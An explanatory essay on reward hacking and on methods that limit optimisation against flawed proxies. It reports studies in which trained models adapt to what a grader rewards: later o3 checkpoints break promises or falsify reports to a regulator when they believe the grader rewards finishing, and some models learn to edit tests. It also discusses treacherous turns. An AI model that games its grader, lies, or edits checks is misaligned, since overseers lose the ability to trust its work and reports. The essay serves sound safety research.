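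Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

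Turner argues that training need not produce systems that pursue reward, even though it keeps whatever earns the most reward. It selects equally for systems that pursue anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as clearing rubbish or reaching red things. He also discounts the theorems that guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward behaviour, because they assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than a real one would. An agent can avoid an experience that would change its goals, just as a person can avoid cocaine because it would be so rewarding.

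Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about how to get it, which training could then strengthen. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that reliably abandons its task to try to manipulate the reward signal. High rates of cheating don't refute him, because a model that rewrites a test may only have learned an unintended way of finishing tasks.

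### An actor that works against its grader

Turner also criticises designs that deliberately make a system aim at a score. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. The designer then needs a grader that no plan can fool, because the actor is looking for exactly the plans that would fool it. Turner thinks nobody can build such a grader. He blames the design rather than the difficulty of the actor's task, because an actor seeking high ratings for making diamonds and one seeking high ratings for petting dogs would both end up exploiting their graders.

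He illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself. Suppose he can study for four hours, which she would rate 8 out of 10, or forge a letter of praise from his teacher, which she would rate 10. If he cares about her ratings, he forges the letter, and as he gets cleverer he finds better ways to fool her. If he cares about working hard, the forgery doesn't appeal to him, because it involves no studying. He also walks away when his friends start talking about a computer game before a maths lesson, because he predicts that he will be distracted, and he does so without considering how anyone would rate this.

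This kind of value guides the boy's search for plans, so he isn't looking for ways to exploit it. If he understands his own mind well enough, he will also avoid plans that might trick him into thinking he is working, since they would lead to less work. Turner concludes that such a value doesn't have to be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school.

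Critics reply that the boy still compares studying with forgery by some standard, as any capable planner must. If his standard differs from the one his mother meant, he will find plans that satisfy it and disappoint her. A boy who values difficult challenges instead of hard work might keep enrolling in harder courses as his grades fall. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one may reward an agent for producing it, and the agent may come to value pictures. It would then use all its ability to make pictures, and would count that as success.

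This reply doesn't restore the original argument, because the agent still isn't looking for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. But it moves the problem earlier, to when the trainer has to instil the intended value and check that the agent has it. Turner's two pupils resemble the AI that slightly overvalues green tea, whose errors do little harm as long as they stay small. The agent that values pictures has made a large error about something it can produce in bulk. Nobody has shown which kind of error tends to remain after training.

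Another objection is that the chisel account covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online call for proofs or experiments, cites Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner's 2022 argument was about algorithms that don't plan with a model of the world. A program that looks ahead and picks the move with the highest predicted reward is built to maximise that prediction, however training shaped the rest of it.

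### Do models adapt to what the grader rewards?

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed.

The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and training manuals. One collection describes an automatic grader that gives higher scores to one style of Python code and users who prefer another. A matching collection swaps the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, about 20 million tokens, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the model chooses a style out of habit, the two copies should write similar code. The researchers measure how strongly the model seeks reward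 by how much each copy follows the grader described in its own documents.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The users' opposing preference also matters, because a model that learns only that the grader rewards a style may infer that users like it and adopt it to please them.

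To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training.

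In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One collection of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other collection reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
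| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. Someone who tested it only when it held that belief would have found it more honest than the early checkpoint. The results were similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

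Training that rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

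This is the best evidence that training by a score can produce a system that adapts to the score, because a fixed habit of coding or lying wouldn't change with the system's beliefs about the grader. But the trend comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Most of the tasks were short, and the method needed so much adjustment that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

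The results don't settle Turner's narrower claim. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise instead of completing the task, which looks like giving up a task for reward. But keeping a promise isn't an attempt to manipulate the reward signal, and Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. The results do undermine the broader reassurance that reward only ever builds habits, because in this run more training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

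### Are the failures of capable models systematic?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is zero. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%.

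Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using versions of this split adapted to multiple-choice questions and software tests. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because the pattern also appeared among answers to the same question. When they divided the answers to each question at their median length, the longer answers were more incoherent, although about as accurate.

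Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

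Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion is reasonable for errors that nobody's objective rewards. But the tasks they studied had nearly correct objectives, such as choosing the right answer or passing software tests, and they expect a different result when the training objective is badly wrong. As models become more capable, variance and departures from the training objective should shrink, so the error that remains will be in the objective itself.

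Incoherence is also a share, the fraction of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while systematic error falls. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though total error falls by four fifths. And varied behaviour can serve a single aim. An agent that cheats in half of its runs would count as 50% incoherent, even if every cheat raised the same score.

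The promise-keeping results show how the two lines of evidence fit together. We can apply the squared-error measure to them if we treat all the runs as repeats of one task and count a broken promise as an error.

| Checkpoint | Incoherence, grader rewards finishing | Incoherence, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 76% |
| Late | 13% | 91% |

With training, lying became more systematic where the model believed the grader rewarded lying, and rarer and more haphazard where it believed the grader rewarded honesty. These figures follow from the rates of broken promises, so they aren't independent evidence. But they show that errors can be mostly random under a good objective and still be systematic under a bad one.

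More computation can also make the remaining errors more systematic. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world has fewer chances to average over several attempts, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

### Which conclusions need a maximiser?

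The results about selection hold even if no system is a maximiser. With enough candidates, best-of-n picks Gans's bad answer whether or not the language model has a goal. The theorems about heavy-tailed errors require only a process that keeps high-scoring options. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in trained policies without knowing what those policies had learned to pursue.

A system can do harm without finding the highest possible score. Pan and colleagues' networks needed only to find a policy, keeping the car on the ramp, that scored better than merging. In other cases, how close the system gets to the maximum matters a great deal. In Neth's example, nearly all of the damage happens in the last fifth of the proxy's rise, so a system that stopped before then would do little harm.

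Training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will do whatever maximises that objective. The scenario in which an AI turns all matter into microscopic smiley faces relies on the assumption that it will. The power-seeking theorem and Marklund and colleagues' bound on information both assume an agent that chooses the best policy for a given reward, so they don't directly apply to a trained network whose policy is far from the best. If a network did pursue some learned objective as strongly as these results assume, similar arguments would apply to that objective, and its designers would find it harder to predict which disaster to expect.

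A treacherous turn requires more consistency than ordinary reward hacking, because the system must hold one aim and act on it over a long period, whereas reward hacking can succeed in a single run. Evidence of incoherence therefore counts more against a treacherous turn than against reward hacking. That evidence is still limited, because *The Hot Mess of AI* tested models from 2025 on tasks that were short compared with years of planning.

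A perfect training objective would be enough to make a system safe if the system reliably maximised it, but without that assumption a perfect objective does not guarantee safety. In the maze, the agent might walk to the vase even if the reward for reaching a door were exactly what the designer wanted.

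## Can limiting optimisation keep the benefit and avoid the harm?

A designer who can't write a perfect objective can still limit how strongly a system pursues an imperfect one. In Gans's example of the three answers, choosing among four candidates improves the average answer, but choosing among a hundred makes it much worse. According to Goldilocks' law, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will help, but the law doesn't provide a way to find either.

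A developer who can measure the true reward, even if doing so is slow and expensive, can search directly for the best optimisation strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a theorem that, under best-of-n and two related sampling methods, the average true reward has at most one peak as optimisation gets stronger. The developer can find that peak once, using a slow but trusted judge to score the samples, and keep that setting. Like any form of early stopping, this misses disasters too rare to appear in the samples, and it doesn't work for outcomes nobody can judge. The other methods try to limit the damage without knowing where the peak is.

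### Good enough is not the same as safe

Satisficing, an old idea, means accepting any option that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose Alice tells Bob that any journey under an hour will do. Speeding to the helipad takes 57 minutes, so it qualifies. The threshold rules out only slow journeys, so strange ones, like taking the private jet and skydiving onto the hotel roof, can also qualify. A satisficer might even build a maximiser to do its work, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

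Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as a more precise version of the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that are possible under the base distribution. If actions drawn from the base distribution would almost never hand decisions to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either.

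Picking from the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability, and h(a) is the harm the action does (zero or more), then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

and therefore

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base's expected harm. Suppose one base action in 1,000 causes a disaster with a harm of 1, so the sum is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, where disasters would then make up a tenth of the actions. The argument doesn't use the proxy, so the limit holds however badly the designer specified it.

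Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it can't pick any output more than n times as often as a single draw would. But a quantiliser gets more benefit under the same limit. In Gans's example, best-of-2 and a quantiliser with q = 0.5 both give the bad answer about 4% of the time. The quantiliser gives the good answer the rest of the time, for an average true value of 0.88. Best-of-2 averages 0.81, because it often has only mediocre answers to choose from. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm.

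A badly chosen q still causes harm. With q = 0.02, the quantiliser in Gans's example always gives the bad answer. The limit also applies to brilliant actions. AlphaGo calculated that a human would play its move 37 about one time in ten thousand, so a quantiliser based on human play with q = 0.01 would make that move at most 1% of the time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, argues that quantilising offers little advantage over the underlying model, because a quantiliser is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. In Gans's example, q = 0.5 roughly doubles both the good answers and the bad ones, which is worthwhile if a bad answer wastes a few minutes but terrible if it kills somebody. The post also objects to the amount of computation required. Drawing from the top 1% takes about 100 samples per action. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research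 group, describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

### Where the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The guarantee limits the chance of disaster only if the share of base actions that are disastrous is smaller than q. If that share is 2% and q = 0.01, the upper limit on the probability of disaster is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

Repeated use also weakens a quantiliser's protection against disaster. If each decision carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one in 30 independent decisions is 96%, compared with 3% for the base. The risk can also exceed 100 times the base's when a disaster takes several steps and the quantiliser chooses each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which the base takes once in 1,000 times. The base takes all three once in a billion attempts. The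 quantiliser can take each step a tenth of the time, and so all three once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often as the base. Choosing among whole plans would restore the limit of 100 times, but the system would then have to draw about 100 complete plans and predict the result of each before acting.

Some harms arise only when many actions combine. Suppose 1,000 automated traders share a market that crashes if 50 of them make a large sale on the same day. The base trader makes a large sale one day in 1,000, so on a typical day one trader sells. If large sales score well on the proxy, quantilisers with q = 0.01 can each sell on one day in ten, and about 100 then sell on the same day, enough to crash the market. Someone who assessed each sale separately would have found no harm in the base, and would have wrongly expected none from quantilisers that make large sales 100 times as often.

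Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another gap when designers judge the base by its net results. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden harm of 10. The average is zero, so copying people looks harmless. But a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half and lose 10 every time, and the loss would grow with the size of the hidden effects. Carey proves that if what the proxy leaves out can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base has a guarantee. If it can be bad but never better than some fixed level, the quantiliser has the best guarantee.

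Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games with flawed proxy rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right, and the optimised agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In the third, video pinball, the optimised agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

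Quantilisers, which imitated the top-scoring fraction of human games, beat the optimised agents in all three environments. Compared with ordinary imitation, the strictest quantiliser did much better with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball, the only environment covered by the theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that each quantiliser was a network trained on a limited number of games, so it only approximated the quantiliser in the theorem.

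### Which distance to penalise

Developers of language models more often use a soft limit, usually the KL penalty, which can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends using a different measure of distance and applying it to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions.

They start from a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Let G be the proxy's gain under the new policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. They prove that the true reward, in its own standard deviations, rises by at least

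(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy π and the base policy π₀,

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

where y runs over the combinations of state and action. Where KL averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each combination has become, chi-squared averages the multiple itself, then subtracts one. A combination that has become 1,000 times likelier therefore adds 6.9 to the first average and about 1,000 to the second, each weighted by how often it now occurs. If a policy raises an output's frequency from once in a billion to once in a hundred, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL is only 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000.

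The bound guarantees an improvement when G/√χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). This is another form of Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, where √χ² is the distance travelled and r is the cosine of the angle between proxy and true reward. In Gans's example, r is 0.88, so the ratio has to stay above 0.48.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | χ² | G/√χ² | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.844 |
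| 18 | 1.07 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.748 |
| 19 | 1.11 | 5.0 | 0.47 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 37 | 0.20 | 0.466 |

The guarantee stops holding between 18 and 19 candidates, exactly where the true value falls below its starting level of 0.743. The two points match exactly only because the example has three possible answers. With more possible answers, the bound is usually stricter than necessary, because it is based on the most harmful errors that the correlation allows.

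Comparing the states that two policies reach, rather than their actions, matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy penalised the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels under the two policies makes the problem obvious. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent because there are no later states to drift into.

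Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulations, including versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
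| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, optimisation was disastrous in all three tasks (traffic, glucose and pandemic). The chi-squared penalty prevented this. It achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on visited states did better. For a chatbot, the chi-squared and KL penalties gave true rewards of 16.94 and 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model. The difference between the two penalties is within the noise.

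These results show each method at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst proxy that fits

Laidlaw's method still optimises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy against the worst possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They solve for that worst reward exactly, which gives a guaranteed improvement of

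r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This bound is positive in the same cases as the earlier one and is never lower. For example, when r = 0.9, G = 0.8 and χ² = 1, it guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.40.

The new method did far better than Laidlaw's in the worst case. In the traffic task, under the worst reward consistent with the proxy, its policy scored 268 standard deviations below the base policy, compared with about 19,600 below for Laidlaw's method. However, the new method's worst case was also below the base policy in the other four tasks, so none of its policies was guaranteed to beat the base.

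On the true reward, the new method did worse than Laidlaw's in three of five tasks and better in two. In those two, Laidlaw's method did almost as well when Liu and colleagues trained its distance-estimating network more thoroughly. In traffic, the new method's improvement was about a quarter smaller than Laidlaw's, because it was designed to allow for rewards that turned out not to apply.

Choosing r is hard. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic task, and seven produced a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Assuming too low a correlation optimises the policy for implausible rewards, while too high a correlation leaves it too dependent on the proxy. The developer can estimate r from a sample of true rewards, but a correlation is a poor measure of rare errors.

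Knowing more about the true reward improves the worst case. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many absurd rewards, and the worst case became positive in both tasks where they tried it, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they allowed features that the true reward used but the proxy left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

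### Distrusting uncertain scores

The penalties described so far depend on how far a policy has moved, whether or not the proxy is wrong there. A pessimistic method instead lowers a score when there is some sign that it is unreliable.

One sign that a score may be unreliable is disagreement between reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another answer 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, but its lowest score is 1, so an optimiser that uses the lowest score picks the first. A milder method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

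Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true objective and found no overoptimisation under either rule, even when choosing among 12,500 candidates. The final true score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With the mislabelled data, plain averaging still led to overoptimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

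Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. If three models all score a bad answer 8, neither rule lowers its score. Models trained on the same judgements are likely to share some errors. In Gans's example, the judges rewarded an irrelevant feature, so five reward models trained on their judgements would probably all reward it too.

Newer evidence is less encouraging than the early results. Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw's and with an ensemble method by Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". On the chatbot task, the ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while Liu's method reached 16.32 and Laidlaw's reached 16.51. The ensemble's policy had the highest proxy score of the three but the lowest true reward. This is one comparison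 on one task, and it doesn't show that shared errors were the cause.

An unfamiliar answer is another warning sign, and detecting one requires only a single reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so Yu, Wu and Block subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidate answers per question.

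| Test | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, 512 candidates | With the penalty, 512 candidates | Penalty alone, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the penalty, extra candidates improved results on school mathematics instead of worsening them. But on the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model completely and choosing the most familiar-looking answer. The penalty had helped by reducing reliance on a reward model that had begun to make the choices worse, and a less accurate reward model would need a stronger penalty.

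Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to correctness. In one case from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty may have responded more to the format than to the mistake. It would not catch a familiar wrong answer, and it might penalise a correct proof that used an unusual method.

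### Correcting the proxy along the way

All these methods leave the proxy unchanged. A developer can also keep collecting human judgements during optimisation and use them to correct the proxy, but then the objective is no longer fixed.

Optimisation can make a proxy's flaws easier to find. In Gans's example, 20 ordinary outputs probably won't include the bad answer. But that answer makes up about a third of best-of-19 outputs, so 20 of those will almost certainly include it. If the developer then corrects the proxy to rank that answer last, best-of-19 gives the good answer nearly every time.

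Feedback during optimisation also lets the developer use earlier results to choose the next comparison. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the developer must choose which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality. Their method for using 300,000 comparisons is to compare every pair among about 775 answers. With feedback, each new answer only needs to be compared with the best so far, so 300,000 reliable comparisons find the best of 300,001 answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, this raises the average gain from about 3.2 standard deviations to 4.6.

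A worst-case analysis can help developers choose which questions to ask people. In Liu and colleagues' traffic task, the reward function under which their main policy did worst put almost all its weight on the distance between cars, so it would make sense to ask about that first.

Continued feedback has to correct the proxy before the damage becomes serious. In Gans's example, the developer finds the bad answer easily because the system is already giving it to a third of its users. Finding an error that late may be acceptable when the system writes summaries, but not when it runs a power grid. Feedback also misses anything that fools the judges, and it can't correct a system that behaves well only until nobody can change it.

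Yu and colleagues point out that people can fairly easily collect examples of high-quality answers but can't list every way to exploit a reward model. After people correct one flaw in a proxy, exploiting another may therefore earn the highest score, as in Arbital's story of the happiness-maximising AI.

### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Guarantee | Information needed | Performance lost |
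|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | None against extreme options that pass the threshold | A threshold | Little, if the threshold is high |
| Quantiliser | Expected harm at most 1/q times the base's, for a single decision | A trusted base and an estimate of its harm | Rare but excellent actions stay fairly rare, and each action takes about 1/q samples |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states | A minimum true gain, which can be negative | The base policy and the proxy's correlation with the true reward | About 15% of the available gain in two tasks, 89% in a third |
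| Training against the worst correlated reward | The same kind of minimum, usually higher | The same, with results that depend heavily on the assumed correlation | True reward below the chi-squared method's in three of five tasks |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | None if every model overrates the same output | Several reward models with different errors | Little in the 2023 tests, though the rule can be too cautious |
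| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Only in a simplified linear model | Typical answers from the base policy | Unusual but correct answers |
| Continued feedback | None in general | People who can judge the optimised outputs before the harm is irreversible | Human time, and the mistakes made before each correction |
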